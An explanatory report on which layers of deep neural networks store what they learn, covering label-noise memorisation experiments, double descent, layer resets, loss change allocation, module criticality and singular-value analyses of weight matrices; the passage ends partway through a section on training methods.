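# Which Layers of a Deep Network Store What It Learns, and Whether Deeper Layers Hold Memorised Content

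## What does a layer learn, and what counts as memorisation?

A deep neural network is a computer program that converts an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a sequence of steps called layers. Layers close to the input are called early, and those close to the output are called deeper or later. Each layer has its own adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts all the weights together, without assigning a task to any one layer. Trained networks rely on some layers far more than on others. This raises the questions of how many layers a network mainly relies on, and whether the deeper ones hold what it has memorised, which is the part of its learning that does not carry over to new data.

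### A small image classifier

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, used a small network to classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each picture is a list of 784 brightness values. The first layer has *H* units, called hidden because they sit between input and output. Each unit multiplies the 784 values by its own 784 weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The *H* results are the layer's activations. A second layer uses them to compute ten scores, one for each digit. Counting the constants, the network has (784 + 1) × *H* + (*H* + 1) × 10 weights, or 39,760 for 50 hidden units.

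Deeper networks stack more layers of the same kind. In the notation of *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017), layer *k* computes *x*ₖ = φ(*W*ₖ*x*ₖ₋₁), where *W*ₖ holds the layer's weights and φ is the non-linear function. The list *x*ₖ is the layer's representation of the input. A layer's width is the number of units in it, and a network's depth is the number of layers.

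Before training, the weights are set to random numbers, called the random initialisation. Many experiments on single layers depend on keeping a copy of these numbers, so that one trained layer can later be reset to its starting weights. Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, which is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 if it is 0.1. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent. One pass through all the examples is an epoch.

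The training loss is a network's average loss on the examples used to train it, and the test loss is its average loss on new examples of the same kind. A network generalises to the extent that its test loss is low.

Most of the experiments use larger designs. A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across the image, so it can detect the same pattern at any position. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which lets a signal bypass the layer. Residual networks, or ResNets, consist of blocks with skip connections. A transformer block, the repeating unit of language models, mixes information between positions in a text and then runs a small fully connected network at each position, with a skip connection around each step.

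### Forms of memorisation

In this report, memorising a training example means fitting it in a way that does not carry over to other examples. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Memorization in deep learning* and found no widely adopted definition; many authors use the word as a synonym for learning or fitting.

Memorisation is clearest when a network learns a wrong label. If someone picks labels at random and labels a photograph of a cat "truck", no other photograph helps to predict that label, so a network can reproduce it only by storing something about that one photograph.

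Correctly labelled examples can need the same treatment when they are unusual. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this with a leave-one-out score:

mem(*i*) = Pr[correct on *i*, trained on all the data] − Pr[correct on *i*, trained on all the data except *i*]

"Correct" here means matching the training label, even if that label is wrong. A typical cat scores near zero, because the network can learn to classify it from the other cats. A mislabelled cat scores near one, and a cat in a very odd pose may too. Computing the score exactly would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets and, for each example, compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, about 32% of training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing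 those examples lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. The high-scoring examples included both mislabelled pictures and rare but genuine ones, and the genuine ones helped the networks classify similar rare pictures in the test set. A high score therefore does not prove that what the network stored is useless, which complicates any claim that some layer holds "the memorised part".

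Language models add two more forms. *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) lists factual knowledge and long word-for-word passages among the things these models memorise. A fact, such as the capital of a country, may occur in thousands of documents and in many wordings, and the model can use it in sentences that were not in its training data. A verbatim passage is a fixed string. One definition in Wei and colleagues' survey counts a string as memorised if a suitable opening makes the model produce it and the string occurs in at most *k* training documents. With a small *k*, this definition can include a leaked telephone number while excluding common knowledge. A network may not handle all four forms in the same layers.

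### What random labels showed

To study memorisation, experimenters usually induce it by adding label noise, which means replacing a chosen fraction of the training labels with random or wrong ones. They can then control the amount of noise, know exactly which examples the network can fit only by memorising, and keep the true labels for comparison. Some experimenters draw the new label from all the classes, including the correct one, so with ten classes "20% noise" makes only about 18% of the labels wrong. Others always pick a wrong class.

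In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with every label drawn at random. The figures below come from runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and without altered copies of the images.

| Network in Zhang and colleagues | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
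|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers of 512 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer of 512 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks fitted random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So the same design, trained by the same procedure to the same training accuracy, can generalise well or not at all. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks'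 ability to generalise does not come from being limited to a simple set of functions, and this still stands.

Networks appear to learn shared patterns in real data rather than simply memorising each example. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks from 100 different random starts for a single epoch. On real data, the networks got many examples consistently right or consistently wrong, which suggests that some examples fit shared patterns and others do not. On random inputs, all examples were about equally hard. When some of the labels were random, the network learnt patterns first. Its accuracy on new data peaked before it had fitted most of the training set, then declined as it fitted the noise. They also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, could hold back the fitting of random labels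 with little harm to learning from real ones. If memorisation can be slowed separately, it is reasonable to ask whether it also happens in a separate part of the network.

### Capacity and the double-descent curve

A network's capacity is the complexity of the training data it can fit. Arpit and colleagues distinguish representational capacity, which covers everything the network could compute with some setting of its weights, from effective capacity, which covers only what a given training procedure can reach. Experimenters mostly vary capacity by changing the network's width. Arpit and colleagues needed wider networks to get the best accuracy on unseen data when they trained on MNIST with noise than when they trained on clean MNIST. They suggested that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learnt from the real examples. They did not see this pattern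 with random labels on CIFAR-10.

Attri and Guth (2026) have since measured this requirement in *Memorization in image classification* by training convolutional networks of eight widths on 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of images, so doubling the training set required networks about 1.3 times as wide. Because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, that means about 1.7 times as many weights. Networks of a broad range of widths could fit true labels, although the estimated exponents for true and random labels overlap.

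Networks needed fewer passes through larger training sets, however. By the curve that Attri and Guth fitted to their results, a network had to go through 3,125 randomly labelled images about 59 times to learn 95% of them, but only about 36 times when there were 50,000. Arpit and colleagues had reported the opposite in fully connected networks, which needed more epochs for larger noisy training sets. Attri and Guth ran each of these settings only once and offer no mechanism, so the disagreement is unresolved. They have stronger evidence from 20 networks trained on the same random labels from different starting weights. All 20 gave matching predictions on the training images but confident, contradictory predictions on new ones. A memorising network's predictions outside its training data thus depend heavily on its starting weights.

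The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a network can fit all its training data. In the MNIST experiment of Belkin and colleagues, with 4,000 training images and ten classes, it was about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units. As a very small network is made wider, test error first falls because the network learns more of the real pattern. It then rises as the network begins to fit noise, peaks near the threshold, and falls again as width increases further, often to below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues named this curve double descent, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back to three decades before their work and shows that it also occurs in linear models.

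Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the curve in ResNets, plain convolutional networks and transformers, most strongly with label noise. Their informal explanation is that at the threshold there is effectively only one way for the network to fit the data, so making it fit even a few wrong labels badly damages its other predictions. They suggest that a much wider network has many ways to fit the data, and training finds one that fits the wrong labels while leaving most other predictions intact. More label noise or more training data moves the threshold towards larger networks.

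Later work has reproduced the effect. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, saw a higher peak with more noise on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the curve in networks trained on modular arithmetic, where stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger sizes. However, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that suitable regularisation, such as weight decay or early stopping, should remove the peak, and that studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not show one. Findings about layers near the threshold may therefore have little relevance to such models.

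### Stored in the weights, visible in the representations

"Where is the memorised content?" can refer either to the weights that store the content or to the representations in which it becomes visible when some input elicits it. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) starts from the observation that after training, the weights are all that remains of the training data, whereas activations are computed anew for each input.

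A model can store a lot of label noise and express little of it in its predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proved that all models that fit their noisy training labels perfectly store the same amount of label noise, equal to the number of examples times the average uncertainty of a label given its input. In one of his examples, with 4,096 training points, every such model stores about 2,400 bits. Yet a model that copies the label of the nearest training point made 12.5 percentage points more errors on new inputs than the best possible classifier, while one built to consult its stored labels only for inputs it had been trained on made 0.1 points more. Nikolaou compares whole models, but a deep network can also store information in one layer and express it in another. For example, an early layer's weights might learn to detect a smudge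 in one mislabelled picture, the middle layers might carry the signal forward, and the last layer might turn it into the wrong label. That label would then be readable from the representations only near the output, although the early layer's weights are just as necessary for producing it.

To save computing time, Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. This shortcut failed completely to detect memorised examples, and they concluded that most memorisation happens below the last layer. They could not tell which of the lower layers was responsible, because all of them together produce the representation that reaches the last layer.

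## How can the contribution of a single layer be measured?

Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so running a layer alone doesn't show how much it contributes. Researchers instead undo one layer's training and see how the network's performance changes, measure how far the layer's weights moved during training, attribute part of the fall in loss to each weight, or look for learned structure in the weight matrix. These methods measure different things, and only some of them give shares that add up to a whole.

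### Resetting one layer

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested single layers by resetting them. They saved a copy of all the weights before training and after each epoch. Let *W*ₖ(0) be the starting weights of layer *k*, *W*ₖ(*t*) its weights after epoch *t*, and *W*ₖ(*T*) its final weights.

- Re-initialisation replaces *W*ₖ(*T*) with *W*ₖ(0), the exact random numbers the layer started from.
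- Rewinding replaces *W*ₖ(*T*) with *W*ₖ(*t*) for some earlier epoch *t*.
- Re-randomisation replaces *W*ₖ(*T*) with new random numbers, drawn in the same way as the original ones.

The other layers keep their trained weights, and there is no further training before the test.

Neither the original random weights nor a new random draw contains anything from the training data, but their effects can differ greatly. In a small fully connected MNIST network, re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to guessing, while every layer after the first tolerated re-initialisation. A likely reason is that the other layers adapted during training to weights near *W*ₖ(0), not to a new draw. So if re-initialising a layer does no harm, the network can do without what the layer learnt, though it may still need the layer. If the network fails when a layer is rewound to its initial weights but works when the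 layer is rewound to epoch 5, the layer had learnt what the network needs from it by epoch 5.

A layer is critical if resetting it ruins the network's predictions, and ambient if resetting it makes almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues set no universal threshold between the two because the difference was clear in their networks. The result depends on what counts as one layer. Zhang and colleagues reset whole ResNet blocks at once, whereas Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) reset each convolution separately in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*.

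### What the sign of a contribution means

Wang and Yang (2022), in *With Greater Distance Comes Worse Performance*, turned the reset into a number, the layer contribution:

contribution of layer *k* = loss with layer *k* re-initialised − loss of the intact network

A layer's contribution is usually positive when measured on the training loss, because training is designed to lower that loss. On the test loss, a positive contribution means that what the layer learnt carries over to new data, while a negative one means that the network's loss on new data is lower without it.

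Suppose, as an invented example, that a four-layer network has a training loss of 0.01 and a test loss of 0.60. Resetting layer 1 raises the test loss to 2.30, so the layer's contribution is +1.70. With ten classes, a network that gives every class the same probability also has a loss of 2.30. Resetting layer 4 raises the training loss to 0.35 but lowers the test loss to 0.52, so that layer's contribution is −0.08. Training layer 4 therefore helped the network fit its training examples but raised its loss on new ones.

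Wang and Yang take a negative contribution on test loss to mean that the layer stores a lot that does not generalise, and that this does more harm than the layer's useful features do good. But resetting a layer can also lower the loss by making the network less confident. Suppose the intact network classifies 85% of new images correctly, giving the right label a probability of 0.99 on those images and only 0.02 on the other 15%. Its average loss is 0.60. If the reset changes these probabilities to 0.85 and 0.08, the loss falls to 0.52 with no change in the network's answers. A negative contribution is better evidence of memorisation if the number of errors also falls, and Zhang and colleagues used errors to score their resets.

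Label noise allows a more direct test, because the experimenter knows the true labels. The recovered-label loss, which Wang and Yang call "resilience", is the average loss on mislabelled training examples, measured against their true labels. For example, a photograph of a dog might have the training label "truck". If resetting a layer raises the probability of "dog" from 0.02 to 0.6, the loss against the true label falls from 3.9 to 0.5. A similar fall across all the mislabelled pictures would show that the layer's training helped to produce the wrong labels, although the layer might only be passing on a signal that an earlier layer had stored.

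### Distance from initialisation

The distance of a layer from its initialisation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its weights:

distance = ‖*W*ₖ(*T*) − *W*ₖ(0)‖

Wang and Yang call this "layer utilisation". It takes little computation and needs only the two sets of weights, with no data. But the raw distance is misleading when layers differ in width. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, and one that connects 100 to 100 has ten thousand. If both end up at a distance of 5, the root-mean-square change per weight is 5/√1,000,000 = 0.005 in the wide layer and 5/√10,000 = 0.05 in the narrow one. If every weight changes by the same amount instead, the raw distance is ten times larger in the wide layer. So when an experiment varies a network's width, the raw distance can show a trend that comes only from the number of weights.

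One correction is to divide the change by the square root of the number of weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. Another is to compare the change with the size of the starting weights, which are usually smaller in wide layers. If the starting weights have a typical scale of one over the square root of the width, they are about 0.03 in the wide layer and 0.1 in the narrow one. The changes are then 16% and 50%, so relative to its starting weights the narrow layer has moved about three times as far as the wide one, rather than ten times as far.

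No version of the distance has predicted well which layers matter. Zhang and colleagues tried the normalised distance and the largest change in any single weight, and neither clearly tracked which layers could withstand re-initialisation. Chatterji and colleagues used the operator norm, which is the most that the change in weights can stretch any input, and also saw no difference between critical and non-critical layers. Squared distances add up across layers, so a layer can be assigned a share of the network's total squared movement, for example 30%, but a layer can move a long way without improving the predictions.

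### Loss Change Allocation

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, combined movement with its effect on the loss. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, divides the change in training loss among the individual weights. For one training step, the allocation to a weight is approximately:

allocation = slope of the training loss with respect to the weight × change in the weight

Suppose one weight increases by 0.1 where the slope of the loss is −2, and another increases by 0.05 where the slope is +1. Their allocations are −0.2 and +0.05, so the loss changes by about −0.15. A negative allocation means that the change in the weight reduced the loss, which is the opposite of the sign convention for layer contribution. A layer's total is the sum of the allocations for all its weights over all training steps.

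These totals add up to the whole change in loss because of a standard result in calculus. If θ is the list of all the network's weights and *L* the training loss, then

*L*(θ at the end) − *L*(θ at the start) = ∫ ∇*L*(θ) · dθ

where the integral follows the path that the weights took during training. In practice the steps are too long for the simple product to be accurate, because the slope changes within a step. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the simple products overstated the fall in loss by nearly 1,200%. Lan and colleagues therefore averaged the slopes at the start, middle and end of each step in the proportions 1:4:1, which cut the error to 0.03%. The slopes have to come from the whole training set rather than a small batch. This took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one graphics processor, even for a network with only 273,000 weights.

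In two MNIST networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, one fully connected and one convolutional, the weight changes in every layer lowered the training loss overall. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the changes in the first and last layers raised the loss overall, consistently over ten runs, but the changes in the layers between them lowered it by more.

Lan and colleagues then froze these layers at their random starting weights. Freezing the first layer didn't help, because the other layers then helped less. Freezing the last layer lowered both the training loss and the test loss. In another convolutional network, AllCNN, the last layer also hurt, but freezing it raised the training loss. A positive total therefore doesn't prove that a network would do better if that layer were left untrained.

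The last layer of the ResNet may have been reacting too late. Training used momentum, which blends each update with earlier ones, and at the usual setting of 0.9 the information in an update is on average nine steps old. Reducing this delay for the last layer only changed its effect from hurting to helping, but its neighbours began to hurt. So a layer's total partly reflects how quickly it reacts compared with the others. The layers also tended to make progress together. In the fully connected MNIST network, all three layers shared 12 of the 20 steps on which each helped most.

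These measurements don't distinguish memorising from generalising, because a layer that helps to fit a wrong label also lowers the training loss. But the calculation works for any loss, and Lan and colleagues point out that comparing a layer's totals on training and test data would show whether it overfits.

### Why the effects of resets do not add up

Two invented networks, each with two weights, *a* and *b*, show how resets differ from Loss Change Allocation. In each network, both weights start at 0 and move together to 1, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.

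| Loss function | Contribution of *a* | Contribution of *b* | Effect of resetting both | Loss Change Allocation to *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − *ab* | +1 | +1 | +1 | −½ and −½ |
| (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | 0 | 0 | +1 | −½ and −½ |

In the first network, each weight is useless without the other, so resetting either one destroys everything the network learned, and the contributions add up to twice the total. In the second, either weight is enough on its own, so resetting only one changes nothing, and the contributions add up to zero. The allocations add up to −1 in both cases.

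Real networks behave like this too. Zhang and colleagues re-initialised the residual blocks of a 152-layer ResNet one at a time, leaving out the first block of each stage. Test error on CIFAR-10 averaged 8.74% across these resets, against 8.54% for the intact network. Resetting all the ambient layers together gave poor results, but with a better choice of layers they could reset about half of the network at once with much less damage. The number of ambient layers is therefore not a measure of how many layers a network could do without at the same time.

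Loss Change Allocation does give each layer a share, but that share depends on the path a particular training run took. In the first network, if *a* had reached 1 before *b* moved at all, the method would have assigned all the credit to *b*, even though the finished network would be identical.

### Module criticality and information in the weights

A reset tests only one point, the start. Chatterji and colleagues looked at the whole line between a layer's starting and final weights:

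*W*(α) = (1 − α)*W*(0) + α*W*(*T*)

At α = 1 the layer is fully trained, and at α = 0 it is re-initialised. They also added random noise with standard deviation σ to the weights. The module criticality of a layer is the smallest value of

α² × distance² / σ²

for which the expected training error stays below a chosen limit, with α and σ between 0 and 1. A layer has low criticality if it can go most of the way back to its start and also tolerate a lot of noise. Consider two invented layers, both at a distance of 10 from their start. One tolerates α = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, which gives a criticality of 100. The other needs α = 0.8 and tolerates only σ = 0.02, which gives 160,000. Their distances are the same, but the network depends far more on the training of the second.

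Chatterji and colleagues added up the criticality of all layers to get the network criticality, which they used to predict the gap between training and test error. With the limit set at 10% training error, they ranked nine network designs by criticality and by the size of this gap. The rank correlation was 0.55 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the two rankings agreed on about 78% of the pairs of networks. The two best older measures reached 0.42 and 0.38 on CIFAR-10. Criticality was also higher in a ResNet trained with 20% corrupted labels than in one trained with the true labels. But a single layer's criticality depends only on the training error, so it doesn't show whether the layer is critical for fitting real patterns or wrong labels.

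Their theory also relies on a conjecture that moving trained weights back towards their initial values and adding noise does not improve the test error. The negative contributions that Wang and Yang report seem to contradict this. The conflict may arise partly because the conjecture is about the number of errors, while Wang and Yang measured the loss, which can fall when a network merely becomes less confident.

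Achille and colleagues approached the problem through description length: how precisely must one specify the weights for the network to keep its training loss low? Their definition uses two probability distributions over the weights, *P*, chosen before seeing the data, and *Q*, chosen afterwards. *Q* should make the following sum as small as possible:

average training loss under *Q* + β × KL(*Q* ‖ *P*)

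The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much *Q* differs from *P*, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The information in the weights is the KL term for the best *Q*. If large changes to the weights barely affect the loss, *Q* can stay broad and close to *P*, and the information is low.

The result depends heavily on the choice of *P* and *Q*. If both are normal distributions, it reduces to a form of Fisher information, which reflects how sensitive the network's predictions are to small changes in the weights. If *P* is the distribution of trained weights, averaged over all possible training sets, it becomes Shannon's mutual information between the weights and the data. For one toy problem, Achille and colleagues obtained 4,000 to 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) with the first choice and about 4 with the second, so figures are comparable only if they use the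 same choice of *P* and *Q*.

They measured whole networks in their experiments. For example, a ResNet trained on fewer of the CIFAR-10 classes had less Fisher information. But the definition also gives a share for each layer if *P* and *Q* treat the layers as independent, because the KL terms then add up. Module criticality is closely related. For two normal distributions of the same width σ, one centred on *W*(0) and the other on *W*(α), the KL term is exactly half of α² × distance² / σ². These shares of a description length can change when the network's behaviour does not. Lan and colleagues point out that doubling the weights of one ReLU layer and halving those of the next changes each layer's Fisher information but not the loss.

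### Singular values and the learned part of a layer

Another approach is to measure how much of a trained weight matrix still resembles the random matrix it started as. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, 512 of them for a matrix with 512 rows and 512 columns. Each pattern maps one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its singular value is its strength.

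Random matrix theory predicts the singular values of a matrix without any learned structure. If an *n* × *m* matrix, with *n* at least as large as *m*, contains independent random weights of standard deviation σ, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts its singular values between

σ√*n* (1 − √(*m*/*n*)) and σ√*n* (1 + √(*m*/*n*))

For a 512 × 512 matrix with σ = 1/√512, this range is 0 to 2. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) describes the usual interpretation, which is that a trained matrix is a signal plus noise and the values outside the range belong to the signal. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) treats a similar split as a modelling device, not a literal description of trained networks. A second test is whether the numbers that make up each pattern follow a normal distribution, as they do if the matrix is random.

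Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, applied these tests to small CIFAR-10 networks and to large image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most of each matrix they examined still looked random after training, and in the fully connected layers only the patterns with the largest singular values were clearly non-random. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, report that 14.3% of the singular values in the first hidden layer of a fully connected CIFAR-10 network had patterns that differed from random ones.

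They also set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, to see which ones the network needed. In one convolutional layer of a network trained on true labels, they could remove about 90% of the values before training accuracy dropped sharply. When all the labels were random, the limit was about 30%. They concluded that the network stores label noise mainly in singular values of intermediate size, even though the patterns there look random. This seriously limits the use of the tests for finding memorised content, since that content can look like leftover randomness.

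Filtering out the small and intermediate values and slightly reducing the largest ones raised test accuracy by up to 6% in networks trained with label noise. It did not help networks that had continued training long after fitting every label. Staats and colleagues believe that these networks no longer had a clear boundary between the rule and the noise.

Learning can also go undetected when the weights barely change. Thamm and colleagues trained a network under this condition and found that the singular values of its second hidden layer had hardly changed. Yet re-initialising that layer reduced the test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%. They recommend instead analysing the difference between the trained and initial weights, *W*(*T*) − *W*(0), which removes the random initial values. In the same network, this difference contained a few clearly non-random patterns.

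The figures for language models are larger but less certain. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) examined 11 transformers' attention matrices, which control how a model mixes information between positions in a text. In LLaMA-2-7B's query matrices, an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values (37%) lay above the paper's threshold. These held 87.8% of the energy, the sum of the squared singular values. In LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices, the singular values above the threshold held only 43.1% of the energy.

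Much of this may not be learned structure. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise level of a square matrix as half its median squared singular value. Combined with the textbook formula for the upper limit, this estimate puts the threshold at twice that median. In a purely random square matrix, about 31% of the singular values lie above this threshold, and they account for 72% of the energy. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found no significant outliers in the attention-output matrices they examined in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Dewage and colleagues counted an average of 1,490 in those of the closely related LLaMA-3-8B.

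The singular values below the threshold also contain more than noise. When Dewage and colleagues removed 7,013 of them from the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66% to 25%, the level of guessing. Staats and colleagues (2024) found that even the smallest singular values carry information in language models, and that removing them after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) significantly degrades performance.

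The two groups also disagree about depth. Dewage and colleagues report that the share of energy above their threshold falls from early to late layers. Staats and colleagues compared two value matrices in Pythia, a smaller language model, and found many more large singular values in block 20 than in block 2. The two groups used different models and different estimates of the random range, so it remains unclear whether early or deeper layers of language models contain more learned structure.

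## How does the number of layers in use change with network size and task difficulty?

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues used re-initialisation to find out how many layers image classifiers rely on, varying the networks' width and depth and the difficulty of the task. Their main experiments left out weight decay and batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's activations to a standard range), because both can change weights or representations for reasons unrelated to the task.

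### Fully connected networks

The MNIST network in which only the first layer was critical had three hidden layers of 256 units. A network with five such layers also had only one critical layer. The test loss followed the same pattern as the test error rate, so resetting the ambient layers did not much affect the network's confidence either.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first layer of a large enough network can do most of the processing the task needs. A later layer with random weights then only mixes the first layer's results in random proportions and sets negative sums to zero. If the first layer has already separated the ten digits, they mostly stay separate after this mixing, and the trained layers further on can still use the result. The researchers also considered whether the slopes used in gradient descent may grow on their way back from the output to the input, so that training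 changes the early layers most. They doubted this because it would produce a gradual change from layer to layer, whereas the contrast between the first layer and the rest was sharp.

The experiments on width support this account. For each width, Zhang and colleagues trained five networks and averaged the drop in accuracy from resetting each layer except the first. On MNIST, the drop shrank as the networks got wider. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of classes and a similar number of training images but is harder to classify. The trend was the same but weaker, which they took as a sign that a harder task needs more trained layers. They also warn that robustness is hard to compare between tasks. Fully connected networks are much less accurate on CIFAR-10, so resetting a layer can lower their accuracy by less.

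### VGG networks and ResNets

VGG networks are convolutional networks of 11 to 19 layers without skip connections. On CIFAR-10, many of their layers were critical. Most of these were near the input, and the deeper layers could be reset with little effect.

In ResNets, the critical layers were spread through the network. A ResNet has several stages, and from one stage to the next the image shrinks and the number of patterns each layer detects doubles. The first block of a stage therefore needs a skip connection with its own weights to convert the input to the new shape, while the skip connections in the other blocks pass the input on unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that each stage behaved like a small VGG network, with critical layers at its start and ambient ones after them.

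On ImageNet, more blocks were critical. This was clearest in the smallest network, ResNet-18, where even many blocks with an unchanged skip connection did not tolerate a reset. The larger ResNets had more blocks to spare. The test errors of the intact networks also suggest that the harder task made more use of depth:

| Layers in the ResNet | CIFAR-10, basic training | CIFAR-10, with weight decay and batch normalisation | ImageNet, basic training | ImageNet, with weight decay and batch normalisation |
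|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.4% | 5.5% | 41.1% | 31.5% |
| 34 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 39.9% | 27.2% |
| 50 | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.8% | 25.0% |
| 101 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 32.9% | 22.9% |
| 152 | 8.5% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 22.6% |

With basic training, going from 50 to 152 layers made no difference on CIFAR-10 but lowered the ImageNet error by almost three percentage points.

The ambient blocks in ResNets also tolerated re-randomisation, but the final layer tolerated only re-initialisation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skip connection carries most of the signal around an ambient block, so the block's particular random weights hardly matter. "Ambient" can therefore mean something different in a fully connected network, where the signal has to pass through the reset layer and the other layers must be able to work with what its initial random weights do to the signal.

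Weight decay and batch normalisation lowered the errors considerably but left a clear division between critical and ambient layers. With them, rewinding many layers of ResNet-50 to the end of the first epoch unexpectedly raised the error more than rewinding them to the start of training. On CIFAR-10, the weights of some layers were further from their starting values after one epoch than at the end of training, so early training may have moved these weights too far before later training brought them back. The distances on ImageNet did not clearly match this explanation.

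### Resetting several layers together

If a network can do without what some of its layers learnt, it is in effect a smaller network, which might help to explain why large networks generalise. Some classical bounds on test error grow with the number of weights, *m*. Suppose that a fraction ρ of the weights can return to their starting values, which contain nothing from the training data, and that this raises the training error by at most ε. Zhang and colleagues show that such a bound then has to count only the remaining weights:

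test error of the reset network ≤ training error of the intact network + ε + penalty for (1 − ρ)*m* weights

If 60% of a network's ten million weights tolerate a reset, the penalty in the bound is the same as for a network with four million weights. Such bounds are usually too loose to be informative about real networks. The argument also requires resetting all the chosen layers at once, which most ambient layers do not tolerate.

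In the MNIST network with five hidden layers, resetting every layer after the first at once seriously damaged performance. Resetting two out of every three layers did slightly less damage, and the network still performed well when every other layer was reset. A plausible reason is that a trained layer can correct some of the distortion from one untrained layer before it, but not from several in a row.

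The results for ResNets on CIFAR-10 were similar. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the blocks except the first of each stage, ResNet-18 still performed fairly well, but the deeper networks did not. The comparison is uneven, because four blocks were reset in ResNet-18 and 46 in ResNet-152. In another test, they took a ResNet with four stages of four blocks and put random weights into one block of every stage at once. Accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 88.2%.

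They also compared freezing layers at their random starting weights with removing them. The two versions performed similarly on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the network performed significantly worse with the layers removed. An untrained layer can therefore improve performance, since random mixing followed by a non-linear step gives the trained layers more combinations to use.

### Distance and robustness

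Distance from initialisation partly matched which layers were critical in some of Zhang and colleagues' networks, though not in those trained on MNIST. In a 16-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the deeper layers could be reset with little effect, even though some of their weights had changed a lot. But their root-mean-square change was smaller than that of the early layers, so this measure did match the pattern of critical and ambient layers. In ResNet-50 with basic training, critical layers had moved slightly further from initialisation than ambient ones. With weight decay and batch normalisation, the relation was unclear.

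In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, Zhang and colleagues call ambient layers "robust" and write that in many cases these layers hardly change during training. Some connection between robustness and small changes is unavoidable, because resetting a layer that never changed has no effect. Layers that changed a lot and still tolerate a reset are more informative, because in these the distance from the initial weights overstates how much the network relies on what they learnt.

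### Training methods and other image models

Networks with the same design and task can differ in how many critical layers they have. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) compared fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. They re-randomised one layer at a time and measured how much the network's output probabilities changed on 10,000 images, on a scale from 0% (no change) to 100% (completely different predictions).

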